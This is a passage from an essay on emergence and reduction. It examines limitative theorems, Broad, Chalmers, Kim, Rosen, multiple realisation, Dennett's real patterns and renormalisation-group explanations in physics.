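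His remark about certification is more defensible. To certify that a 16-bit string has no shorter program, one has to show that each of the 65,535 programs of fewer than 16 bits either outputs something else or never stops. For some languages, a few of these cases might be very hard to prove, and one might even be unprovable in a given theory. But whether a string this short has a shorter program depends mostly on the language. For any 16-bit string, one can design a language in which a one-bit program prints it. Kolmogorov complexity is informative about long strings, for which the choice of language hardly matters.

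### When averages are enough

Ruffini accepts that some large-scale laws can be found, and he lists several reasons why physics has so many, including symmetries, conservation laws and renormalisation. The simplest is averaging. If a quantity is the average of M weakly correlated contributions, its typical fluctuation shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and the distribution of its values approaches a bell curve, which two numbers describe completely. The share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses is usually within one percentage point of a half, although the sequence of tosses is almost certainly incompressible. For 10²² tosses, the typical deviation is about five parts in a trillion.

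This is why the pressure of a gas is steady. A grain of pollen in water receives around 10¹⁸ molecular kicks per second, as Ruffini notes, and a single number, the diffusion constant, summarises their effect on how far the grain drifts. In both cases the starting state may be as random as the tape in his construction, but the coarse-graining averages the random details instead of reading them out one by one.

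Ruffini calls these cases exceptions. They may be exceptions among all possible strings and rules, but they cover a large part of physics, and physicists can often derive them. For example, they can use the central limit theorem to derive the statistics of an average from assumptions about its parts. Ruffini's conclusion that higher-level regularities "cannot be mechanically derived from lower-level rules" is therefore too broad. His theorems at most rule out a procedure guaranteed to find the best description of every system.

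Averaging works only if the contributions are weakly correlated and the average is what one wants to know. It fails for a computer's memory. One can measure very accurately the proportion of bits that are 1 and still have no idea what the program will print, because changing a single bit can change the entire output.

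## Arguments that some wholes have causal powers of their own

Bits in a computer's memory, cells in the Game of Life and spins in the Ising lattices obey the same laws in a large system as they would anywhere else, even when the whole is hard to work out from the parts. Emergentists claim that some other wholes have strongly emergent properties, which do not follow even in principle from all the facts about the parts. Many add that these properties can affect the parts.

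### Determined but not deducible

The British philosopher Broad gave the classic account of emergence in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925). He considered a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a certain arrangement. He called its behaviour emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of these parts on their own or in other kinds of whole. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do from its construction and from how springs and wheels behave elsewhere.

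Broad pointed out that even simple predictions need a law of composition as well as facts about the parts. Two taps that each deliver a known amount of water per minute may not deliver the sum together, because they may share a pipe. In mechanics, one general law covers all such cases, since forces add as vectors. Broad thought chemistry had no such general law. As far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying silver chloride, not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Yet he also wrote that silver and chlorine "completely determined" these properties, because the same elements in the same arrangement always have them. Emergence in his sense is therefore compatible with the parts fixing the whole, provided the laws include a special one for silver chloride.

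Chemistry turned out to be a poor example. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms, and the same general laws apply to the electrons and nuclei of every compound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* dates the decline of Broad's school to such developments in quantum chemistry and, later, molecular biology.

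Chemistry did not undermine another of Broad's examples. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers and the ability to perceive atoms. According to Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell.

The philosopher David Chalmers considers conscious experience the one clear case of strong emergence. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one but without consciousness. He thinks that a person's brain state does determine their experience in the actual world, but only because further basic laws connect the two. Both reasons are controversial, and neither uses a limitative theorem.

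A strongly emergent property need not have any causal powers. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities, such as experience, from emergent behaviour, in which the parts move differently because of the whole they belong to. Experience might be a new quality that has no effect on the particles of the brain. Emergent behaviour would require laws that apply only when the parts form certain large configurations.

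Suppose Life had such a law. The usual rule would hold in every small pattern, but a dead cell near a working Turing machine would come alive with two live neighbours instead of three. Someone who had learned the rule from gliders and blinkers would predict the wrong next generation near the machine, however carefully they calculated. Chalmers notes that one could restore completeness by adding the exception to the low-level rule. But the new rule would have to mention the large configuration, and the rule learned from small patterns would still be incomplete.

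### Why undecidable properties are different

The actual Game of Life has no such exception. Its rule holds unchanged inside a Turing machine made of gliders, so by Broad's test the machine counts as mechanical, like the clock. No algorithm can decide the fate of every pattern, but that does not mean any pattern follows a law of its own.

In Chalmers's definition, "deducible in principle" means deducible by an ideal being that starts with all the low-level facts throughout space and time. If it meant "provable in a given theory", the fates of some patterns in Life would count as strongly emergent, as they do by Vojinović's standard. The low-level facts in Life are the states of every cell in every generation, and "this pattern never dies out" summarizes them by saying that every generation contains a live cell. An ideal being would have to survey infinitely many generations to reach this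 conclusion, but would not need a further law. The states of the cells therefore settle whether a pattern dies out, whereas Chalmers believes that two worlds with the same particles at all times could differ in whether anyone is conscious.

The parts can therefore determine an undecidable property, and the facts about them can even logically entail it, although no general algorithm can decide in every case whether the property holds. Chalmers uses gliders to illustrate only weak emergence.

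### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim questioned whether strongly emergent properties could cause anything. Kim (2006), in *Emergence*, accepts Broad's view that the parts can determine a property of the whole that cannot be deduced from them, and explains why adding bridge laws does not change this. Suppose that Jones's C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, are active, and that a bridge law says anyone with active C-fibres feels pain. It follows that Jones feels pain. On Nagel's model this would count as a reduction, but it assumes the bridge law without explaining what the emergentist wants to know, which is why the law holds and why active C-fibres go with pain and not with an itch.

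Kim then argues that such properties have no causal work left to do. With Jones's pain as the example, the argument goes as follows:

1. Jones's pain, M, causes a physical event, the movement of his hand.
2. A physical state of his nervous system, P, fixes M.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the movement of the hand, this is P.
4. M is not identical to P and does not reduce to it.
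5. An event cannot have two separate sufficient causes unless it is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two bullets hit at once.
6. The movement of Jones's hand is not overdetermined in this way.
7. So P causes the movement, and M does not.

The same argument applies if the pain causes only another mental event, such as a wish for aspirin. That wish also depends on a physical state, so the pain could cause the wish only by causing that state. Kim concludes that "Emergentism cannot live without downward causation but it cannot live with it either".

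His own response is to deny step 4 where possible. If "pain" means a state that injury typically causes and that typically causes avoidance, neuroscientists can look for the physical state with that role. Pain is then just that physical state and has the same effects.

The main reply concerns step 5. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* discusses a version of the principle that rules out more than one "complete, independent cause". Unlike the two bullets, either of which could have hit without the other, Jones's pain (M) and the state of his nerves (P) are not independent, because P fixes M. It is therefore no coincidence that both are present whenever he moves his hand.

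A related reply is that the higher-level property may be the better candidate for the cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's redness made the difference. In the same way, Jones would have moved his hand if slightly different nerve cells had fired, as long as he was in pain. Firt (2015), in *The Downward Causation Argument against Emergentism*, goes further, arguing that Kim's kind of argument cannot be coherently formulated.

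These replies make it reasonable to call pain a cause, but they don't show that pain has a power its physical basis lacks. A triangle's redness doesn't act on the pigeon separately from its being scarlet. If causing something means making a difference to it, ordinary wholes have causes and effects of their own, and a reductionist can accept this while holding that the parts determine the whole.

Someone who believes in new powers has to reject step 3 instead. Strong emergentists typically do so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they hold that some physical events depend on powers that appear only at a higher level. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that one kind of free will is strongly emergent and accepts that this conflicts with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. Chalmers leaves open whether there are any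 emergent causes, but he thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find them, because on some interpretations a special law applies only during measurement.

If step 3 were false because a decision had a new power to move an arm, then at some point ions in the brain would move differently from what their charges, their surroundings and the known forces imply. The altered Game of Life shows that this is logically possible, but nobody has established a case of it. The limitative theorems hold in the ordinary Game of Life, where the rule has no exceptions, so they cannot by themselves be evidence that step 3 is false.

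### A robot that acts on a halting question

In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025) nevertheless try to derive strong emergence from the halting problem. They start from digital physics, the idea that the universe is a computer or runs on one. They assume that the universe can carry out only finitely many steps before it ends, and that after the beginning only random information enters from outside. On this view, the universe has to compute each of its states from the one before.

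Some halting questions would be unanswerable in such a universe. A program might halt only after more steps than the universe will ever carry out. A short proof can sometimes show that such a program halts, as it can for one that counts to 10²⁰⁰ and stops. But there is good reason to think that some of these programs have no proof short enough to find.

Murialdo and colleagues hold that a question and its answer are an example of strong emergence if they meet six criteria:

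1. Someone inside the universe can pose the question.
2. The answer is objectively true and not random.
3. Nobody inside the universe can derive the answer from the bottom up.
4. The universe could contain convincing evidence for the answer.
5. Learning the answer can have physical effects.
6. The answer and the evidence for it are discoverable inside the universe, without outside help.

The third and fourth criteria seem to conflict, since the obvious evidence that a program halts is a derivation. The argument avoids this conflict by using a theorem proved by Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues, MIP* = RE, which states that two classes of problems are the same. RE is the class of problems for which a search eventually confirms every "yes" answer, just as running a program that halts eventually confirms that it halts. MIP* is the class of problems for which a verifier with limited time can confirm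 every "yes" answer by questioning several untrusted provers. The provers share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results are correlated, but they cannot communicate.

Questioning someone can establish a fact that the questioner cannot check directly. Murialdo and colleagues illustrate this with a blind woman, Alice, who holds two marbles that feel identical. Bob claims that they differ in colour. Alice puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and asks Bob which is which. If the marbles look alike, he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If he does answer correctly twenty times in a row, Alice can be almost certain that the colours differ.

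The protocol for halting is far more complicated, but the verifier again asks random questions and tests the answers. The time she needs depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. If the program halts, ideal provers can convince her that it does. If it never halts, provers can pass the test at most occasionally, and she can make their chance of passing as small as she likes by repeating it. The provers cannot convince her in this way that a program runs forever.

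Murialdo and colleagues then replace Alice with a robot that conducts the test and acts only if the provers pass. In what they call the "morbid extreme", it launches nuclear weapons. They argue that the robot's behaviour depends on its physical construction, the signals it receives, and the fact that the program halts, which they call "ethereal information". In their view, the last of these points to strong emergence.

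But the robot's next state does not depend on a third source, because its test is a short calculation on the questions it chose and the answers it received. The same circuits, questions and answers always produce the same verdict. If, by extraordinary luck, dishonest provers passed the test for a program that never halts, the robot would still launch the weapons.

To support their claim, Murialdo and colleagues describe two hypothetical universes that are physically identical as far as anyone inside can derive, and in which aliens send the same signals. The program halts in only one universe, and they say that the robot reaches a verdict only where the program halts. But if the robot also asks the same questions in both universes, it must reach the same result, because the same calculation on the same inputs cannot have two results. The same program also cannot halt in one universe and run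 forever in the other, since whether it halts is a mathematical fact. They acknowledge in a note that the answer is probably "logically entailed from the bottom up", and that the two universes are only hypothetical possibilities for a single one.

The mathematical fact helps explain an earlier step, in which the provers send their signals. Because the program halts, there is a strategy that lets provers pass the test reliably, and provers who have found it send the right signals. As with Hofstadter's dominoes, "because the program halts" may be a better explanation of why the weapons went off than a list of signals, but that does not give the fact a separate influence on the robot's circuits.

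### Where the provers would come from

Murialdo and colleagues say they cannot prove the sixth criterion and argue only that it is plausible. The aliens in their example come from outside the universe, which is the kind of help the criterion excludes.

Provers inside the universe would also face its limits. No computable function of a program's length bounds the entanglement they may need. If one did, an algorithm could search all strategies within that bound, to any required accuracy, and so solve the halting problem. A finite universe therefore cannot contain provers that are good enough for every halting program.

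Murialdo and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently complex person or machine might have an emergent property, "O", that supplies correct answers. For example, someone might have a recurring dream that a certain program halts, and use details from the dream to pass the verifier's test. They say there is no evidence for or against O. If O worked through ordinary laws, the universe would have derived the answer after all, contrary to the third criterion. If it worked by luck, the answers would be random and would soon fail the test. If it worked through a new law that applied only to complex systems, that would be strong emergence, but the emergence would be assumed from the start, and a law that made complex brains dream of next week's lottery numbers would be just as emergent.

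The main case study for the sixth criterion concerns Boltzmann brains, hypothetical brains that form in space by chance, complete with false memories. John wants to know whether he is one. He makes a random payment on a blockchain, which sets a hard mathematical problem that depends on his payment, and he checks the published solution in his head. A correct solution is very unlikely to arise by chance or to have been secretly worked out by a small, short-lived brain, so finding one gives him some evidence of an external world.

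This may be good evidence, but computers calculated the solution step by step. John could not derive whether to trust his memories. That is a traditional problem about scepticism, and unlimited computing power would not solve it.

Murialdo and colleagues also define strong emergence more broadly than Chalmers does. They require only that no computer within the universe's finite limits could predict the phenomenon, even if earlier states and the laws logically entail it. This makes strong emergence a limit on what can feasibly be computed. They find it puzzling that a universe could reach a state it lacks the computing power to predict. But if the robot's next state follows from a short calculation on its signals, the universe has enough power to take that step, and nothing in the physics requires it to settle the halting question first.

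### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that organisms differ from machines in how they are organised. He adopted Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever makes something. When an enzyme turns a sugar into another substance, the sugar is the material cause of the product and the enzyme is its efficient cause. A car gets its parts from a factory, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes. Rosen called a system closed to efficient causation if every efficient cause in it is also made inside it, though the system can still take in food and energy.

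He represented this with a metabolism–repair system, which has three maps:

- Metabolism, f: A → B, turns materials into products, so f(a) = b.
- Repair, Φ: B → H(A, B), uses the products to make the metabolism, so Φ(b) = f. Here H(A, B) is a set of possible metabolisms.
- Replication, β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)), uses the metabolism to make the repair map, so β(f) = Φ.

Rosen obtained β from b, which avoids needing a fourth map to make β, a fifth to make the fourth, and so on. Each possible repair map yields some metabolism when it is applied to b. If different repair maps always yield different metabolisms, one can work backwards from a metabolism to the repair map that made it, and β is this backward map. The loop is then complete, because f makes b, b provides β, β makes Φ, and Φ makes f.

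In a small example, the values are the numbers 1 to 6, and each product is replaced by its remainder after division by 7. The metabolism f multiplies by 3, so it turns the material a = 2 into b = 6. Φ multiplies b by 4, and the result becomes the multiplier for the metabolism. Since 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 3, Φ produces f. β recovers Φ by finding the number that leaves a remainder of 3 when multiplied by 6, which can only be 4. The system can therefore restore f from Φ and b, or Φ from f and b, if either is lost.

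Anyone can run this example on a pocket calculator. Rosen nevertheless concluded that organisms are not mechanisms. In outline, he argued:

1. A mechanism is a system whose models can all be simulated by a Turing machine.
2. Its largest model can be split into smallest models and put back together without losing anything.
3. A system that splits up in this way cannot contain a closed loop of efficient causes.
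4. Organisms contain such a loop.
5. So organisms are not mechanisms, and at least one model of an organism is not computable.

### The dispute over Rosen's proof

Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman argued in 2002 that some of Rosen's mathematical formulations are logically problematic. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that his central proof is wrong and that some of its main notions are ill defined. The second step is open to doubt because a Turing machine can simulate a model if an algorithm produces the right outputs, and it is far from obvious why such a model should also split into independent pieces.

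A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied in 2007 that Chu and Ho's criticism did not apply to Rosen's argument because it used the wrong definition of a mechanism. He also stressed that Rosen had to show only that organisms have at least one model that isn't computable, not that they have no computable models.

This makes Rosen's position easier to defend but less significant for biology. The Game of Life has a computable model, the rule that produces each generation from the last. If a function that gives the eventual fate of every pattern also counts as a model, then the game has an uncomputable model too, even though everything in it follows from the rule. So having one uncomputable model would not prevent a computer from reproducing everything an organism does, step by step.

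In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formalism that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Its functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. If closure has a computable expression, being closed cannot by itself make a system uncomputable.

A simple construction shows how this is possible even in a strict version of the loop, where b itself acts as the map that makes Φ. The three equations are

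f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, b(f) = Φ.

Computer programs can satisfy all three equations, even though the equations seem to require each function to exist before the others. Let f be a program that outputs the text of program b when given a. Let b output the text of Φ when given the text of f, and let Φ output the text of f when given the text of b. On any other input, each outputs nothing. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own text and to one another's in this way. Each program stops after finitely many steps.

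A defender of Rosen can object that these programs don't really make one another, because they run on a computer they did not make. The same objection applies to the numerical example, where the rules of multiplication come from outside. This is a fair reason to deny that a simulated cell is alive, but it does not affect whether a program can predict what a cell does.

Mossio and colleagues qualified their result, suggesting that closure might not capture every important property of living systems and that a richer definition could create obstacles to computing. Rosen's description of organisms may be valuable even if his conclusion about computability is wrong. A biologist studying an enzyme does need to ask what makes it, and the answer may lead back to the enzyme's own products.

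### New functions in evolution

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) that nobody can deduce how the biosphere will evolve. They reason that the possible uses of things do not form a well-defined set, so no mathematical theory based on sets can deduce which new uses will appear. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a paint tin or hold a door ajar, and there is no complete list of what else it might do. Organs can also gain new uses. Biologists think that the swim bladder, which helps fish control their buoyancy, evolved from an air-filled organ used for breathing.

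The best objection is that physical laws govern the atoms of the fish and the water around it whether or not anyone has listed the organ's possible uses. Given the starting state, any random events and enough computing power, a simulation would produce fish with gas-filled sacs that keep them at a certain depth. Biologists could then recognise the function, which the physical facts would determine even if nobody could have listed it in advance.

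Kauffman and Roli's argument works better against theories that begin with a fixed list of biological functions. For example, a model of evolution that tracks only how well an organ absorbs oxygen cannot predict that the organ will come to control buoyancy, no matter how long the model runs.

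## Why a higher-level description can explain more

A description of a whole system can explain its behavior better than a description of its parts, even if the whole has no powers that the parts lack. In Hofstadter's network of dominoes, "because 641 is prime" was the better explanation of why one domino never fell, even though the dominoes determined everything that happened. Philosophers have tried to describe what makes such explanations better. For some systems, physicists can also derive from the parts why most facts about them don't affect the behavior of the whole.

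### A square peg and a round hole

The standard example comes from Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), which uses it to defend the autonomy of psychology. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. In principle, one could instead derive that the peg gets stuck from the motion of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought that this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It hides the few relevant facts, the sizes and the rigidity, among an enormous number of irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation is also more general, since it covers pegs made of aluminium or ice.

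Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. The peg's colour has no effect on whether it fits, but the arrangement of its atoms does. Researchers who ask why smoking causes cancer look for the carcinogens in smoke, and these explain the cancer even if they differ between brands. Sober accepts that general laws are valuable, but points out that scientists also look for laws about the details.

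Putnam and Sober are partly answering different questions. The calculation for a wooden peg explains why that peg got stuck, but doesn't show that an aluminium one would get stuck too. Someone would have to do a second calculation and notice that the results agree. But the geometry doesn't explain why one corner of the peg splintered.

### Multiple realisation

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used the generality of higher-level explanations to argue against reducing one science to another. Suppose economics has a law that S₁ brings about S₂. On the model of reduction he was attacking, reducing this law to physics would require a bridge law that matches S₁ with a physical property P₁, another that matches S₂ with P₂, and a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂.

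Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same legal value but one contains more silver, people hoard that one and spend the other. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but one may involve strings of shell beads, another dollar bills, and another signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a very long list joined by "or", and no law of physics is about the things on that list as a group. If money did match a natural category of physics, Fodor wrote, it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

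Multiple realisation is the philosophical term for cases where different physical properties can each amount to the same higher-level property. Fodor combined it with token physicalism, the view that every particular event that any science studies is a physical event. He therefore kept ontological reductionism, in that he took an exchange of money to be nothing more than physical events, but rejected Nagel's derivation of one science's laws from another's. He did not claim that his argument was conclusive. Whether the categories of economics match those of physics is an empirical question, and he admitted that his notion of a natural category was circular, since what counts as a natural category depends on what counts as a law, which in turn depends on what counts as a natural category.

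Logic gates are a clearer example than money. Gliders can form a NAND gate in the Game of Life, and spins can form one in an Ising lattice. A glider and a spin have almost nothing in common, but "the output is 0 only if both inputs are 1" is true of both gates. A proof that a circuit of NAND gates correctly adds two numbers applies to both unchanged.

Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 that multiple realisation undermines higher-level laws. Jade, for example, can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, so tests on jadeite give no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. If pain is physically as different in people and octopuses as Fodor's argument requires, experiments on people may reveal little about octopuses. The objection doesn't affect logic gates, because the proof about the circuit uses only the table of inputs and outputs, which both kinds of gate share by definition. The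 objection is stronger for pain, because nobody knows how much of what psychologists discover about pain follows from its typical causes and effects and how much from human nerves.

As Sober points out, the argument from multiple realisation also assumes that lower-level properties determine higher-level ones, which is one version of reductionism. It is therefore not evidence that the parts fail to determine the whole.

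### Patterns that shorten a description

Putnam's and Fodor's examples leave open what distinguishes a good higher-level description from an arbitrary one. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on compression. He printed six frames of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black and ten white dots alternated to form five black bars. He then added random noise, from very little in one frame to enough to hide the bars completely in another. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if exceptions to the bar pattern are rare, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if it allows any description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has thought of that description.

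Recording the position of each exception takes about ten bits, so a simple list stops saving anything at around 90 exceptions. A more efficient code can still describe a frame with a quarter of its dots wrong in about 730 bits, plus a few for the bars. When half the dots are wrong, it saves nothing. One of Dennett's frames had this much noise, and he denied that it contained the bars, although the same program had printed it.

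Two people can use different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer errors but has to calculate more, and both can get rich from their bets.

Dennett then applied the test to Life. A universal Turing machine on the grid can run a chess program. According to an estimate he quotes, a self-reproducing pattern that included such a machine would have about 10¹³ cells and need a screen 3 kilometres wide. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could often predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of generations. But the prediction fails if the program plays badly or a stray glider hits the machine. Unlike the rule for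 cells, which has no exceptions, generalisations about gliders hold only if nothing gets in the way.

The test counts a pattern as real if it shortens the description of the data at all, so the same data can contain a huge number of real patterns, most of them useless. Manolo Martínez and a colleague have proposed a criterion based on a version of Kolmogorov complexity, but a pattern's usefulness still depends on what someone wants to predict and how much error they can tolerate.

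### Downward entailment

Abbott also treats levels of description as objectively real because they allow shorter descriptions. He accepts that gliders have no causal power, since only the rule turns cells on and off. But he points out that a theorem about Turing machines has consequences for the cells. He calls this "downward entailment" and offers it as a scientifically acceptable replacement for downward causation.

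An engineer cannot build a Life pattern, however large, that reads a coded description of any other pattern and correctly signals whether that pattern will die out. For each design, the rule determines, cell by cell, what happens on an input where the design fails. But explaining why every design fails on some input takes the halting theorem, which is about programs. Every cell still follows the rule, and no higher-level force acts on it.

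Abbott concludes that anyone who describes the grid only in terms of cells has a "reductionist blind spot", because the theorem about Turing machines can't be stated at that level. This is true of someone who refuses to define new terms, but a reductionist can define a Turing machine as a certain kind of arrangement of cells, however long the definition, and then state the theorem. According to Cosma Shalizi's notes *Reductionism* (2025), most people who call themselves reductionists agree that kittens and forests exist, and they explain such things piece by piece, without using Schrödinger's equation to explain how a football bounces off a goalpost.

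### Whether levels are only in our maps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argued in essays from 2007 and 2008 that levels belong to people's models of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers use one model for the air flowing over a wing and another for the metal inside it, because nobody could design an aircraft by calculating the behaviour of quarks. But the same laws govern the wing and the quarks it is made of.

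Yudkowsky also complained that people use "emergence" as if it were an explanation. Almost everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of simpler things, so calling intelligence emergent doesn't help anyone understand it. He did not object to saying that one thing emerges from another if the claim came with a specific model of how this happens.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, posted on the website LessWrong, argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". The first statement implies that consciousness arises from the interaction of smaller things that are not conscious, which rules out both an immaterial soul and the view that each neuron is slightly conscious. The physicist Ross McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2025) uses the word in much the same way, for a property of a system that its parts lack, such as the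 shininess of a piece of gold, which a single gold atom does not have.

Calling a property emergent therefore classifies it without explaining it. A physicist who calls the shininess of gold emergent still has to describe how electrons in the metal reflect light. The label also implies little else about the property. McKenzie notes that people associate emergence with unpredictability, irreducibility and universality too, but that nobody has established whether any of these is necessary or sufficient for a new property.

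Dennett's test is an answer to the claim about maps. People choose their maps, but not which ones work. Describing a Life pattern in terms of gliders often makes the description much shorter, while using cells whose coordinates are prime numbers usually doesn't, and that difference is a fact about Life. Even if the levels are in the map, something about the parts must make certain maps work, and renormalisation is a way to find out what it is.

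### Renormalisation step by step

Renormalisation, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed for magnets and fluids in the 1960s and 1970s, is a repeated coarse-graining. For a magnet, it works like this:

1. Divide the spins into small blocks.
2. Replace each block with a single new spin, for example by majority vote.
3. Work out which interactions between the new spins would produce the same large-scale behaviour.
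4. Shrink the picture so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were, and start again.

The exact coarse-grainings of cellular automata had to work for every starting row. Renormalisation only has to preserve the statistics.

A one-dimensional magnet is simple enough to do exactly. Take a long chain of spins, each +1 or −1, in which only neighbours interact. Let u be the average product of two neighbouring spins, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. In such a chain, the average product of two spins that are two places apart is u × u. If we remove every second spin, the rest therefore form a chain of the same kind, with

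u′ = u².

If u starts at 0.9, it becomes 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. If it starts at 0.8, it becomes 0.64, then 0.41, 0.17 and 0.03. Both chains end up looking like independent spins. The strength of the original interaction affects only how many steps this takes. The exception is when neighbours always agree, in which case u stays at 1.

In two or three dimensions, the third step usually creates new interactions between more distant spins, so physicists have to approximate. Repeated coarse-graining also has more possible outcomes. Above a critical temperature, it leads to independent spins, and below that temperature, it leads to spins that mostly agree. Exactly at the critical temperature, the interactions instead approach a fixed point, at which the blocks behave statistically just like the spins they replaced.

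Near the fixed point, each small difference between two magnets is multiplied by some factor at every step. After ten steps, a factor of 2 makes a difference about a thousand times larger, while a factor of 1/2 makes it about a thousand times smaller. For an ordinary Ising magnet, only two kinds of difference grow: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external field. Others, such as the shape of the crystal lattice or a weak extra interaction between second neighbours, shrink until they no longer matter.

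Very different materials can behave in the same way near a critical point. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature T_c from below, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to (T_c − T)^β, with β about 0.33. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks with the same β as they approach their own critical temperature. Atoms in a fluid are very unlike spins in a crystal, but the differences between them have less and less effect at larger scales. The parts and their interactions therefore explain this case of multiple realisation.

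T_c, by contrast, varies greatly between substances and depends on details that do not affect β. Renormalisation therefore shows that many details are irrelevant to particular large-scale quantities, though they can still affect others, such as T_c.

### Batterman, Laughlin and Pines

The philosopher Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that renormalisation explains why xenon and a magnet have the same β by showing that the differences between them disappear. In his view, a reduction cannot explain this. Deriving each system's behaviour from its atoms would explain that system, but comparing the two derivations would show only that β is the same, not why. Batterman also stressed that renormalisation needs infinite systems, because only they have a perfectly sharp critical point. Real samples are finite, so he concluded that the explanation does not reduce to the theory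 of their finitely many atoms.

Batterman is right that the question about xenon differs from the question about what xenon shares with a magnet. But renormalisation answers the second question by starting with interactions between parts and calculating what happens to them, so a reductionist can call it a reduction. In *Is More Different?*, Mainwood (2006) objects that Batterman conflates several methods of renormalisation when he presents it as a kind of explanation that philosophers had overlooked. Mainwood also denies that the infinite limit has great metaphysical significance, and suggests a definition of phase transitions that applies to finite systems.

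In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines went further than Batterman. They argued that "higher organising principles" govern some states of matter, whatever the microscopic details. In the quantum Hall effect, one of their examples, a very cold, thin layer of semiconductor in a strong magnetic field has an electrical resistance set very precisely by fundamental constants alone, even though every sample has different impurities. Laughlin and Pines accepted that the equations for electrons and nuclei are correct, but denied that such exact results can be deduced from them.

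Mainwood reads Laughlin, Pines and Anderson as allowing that there may be elementary entities but denying that the properties and laws of those entities have a privileged status. He argues that this is a claim about nature and not only about how physicists should do research. He quotes their description of the quanta of sound and similar excitations in a crystal as particles "in exactly the same sense" as an electron in a vacuum, although these excitations cannot exist outside the crystal.

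The precision of the quantum Hall effect is evidence that impurities don't affect it, but not that the laws governing electrons are irrelevant to it. Laughlin's own 1981 explanation applied quantum mechanics to electrons in a magnetic field and used a symmetry of those laws. When physicists can derive an organising principle in this way, they have a reason to ignore most microscopic facts, but the principle still follows from the remaining ones.

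### Butterfield's reconciliation

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argued in *Less is Different* (2011) that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defined emergence as behaviour that is new compared with that of the parts and that stays the same when their details change, and reduction as the deduction of one theory from another. They are compatible because a deduction can have a new and robust conclusion. In his examples, one can deduce such behaviour by letting the number of parts go to infinity, and a weaker version of it appears when the number is finite.

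One of his examples was a roulette wheel with alternating red and black sectors. For any smooth distribution of where the ball stops, the probability of red approaches 1/2 as the number of sectors grows. Suppose the ball's chance of stopping at a point is proportional to the point's distance around the wheel. On a wheel with two equal sectors, red first, the probability of red is only 25%. With 36 sectors it is 48.6%, and with 1,000 it is 49.95%. The value of about one half is new, since nothing about the ball's bias suggests it, and robust, since a different bias would give nearly the same result. It also follows from the bias and the wheel's layout by simple arithmetic.

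This is a good reply to Batterman wherever large finite systems resemble infinite ones, as ordinary magnets do. It does not cover the artificial lattices whose spectral gap is undecidable, because samples of any realistic size may not show how larger ones behave.

### When the steps are computable but the flow is not

Renormalisation cannot make the problem solvable for these lattices either. In *Uncomputably complex renormalisation group flows* (2022), James Watson, Emilio Onorati and Toby Cubitt constructed a renormalisation procedure for the original undecidable lattice. They proved that an algorithm can carry out each step and that repeating the steps leads to one fixed point for materials with a gap and another for materials without. But no algorithm can determine in every case which fixed point a material will reach.

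As with the fate of patterns in Life, there is no contradiction, because the number of steps has no computable limit. If the machine in the lattice runs for a very long time before halting, the flow can seem to approach the gapless fixed point for all those steps and then turn towards the other fixed point.

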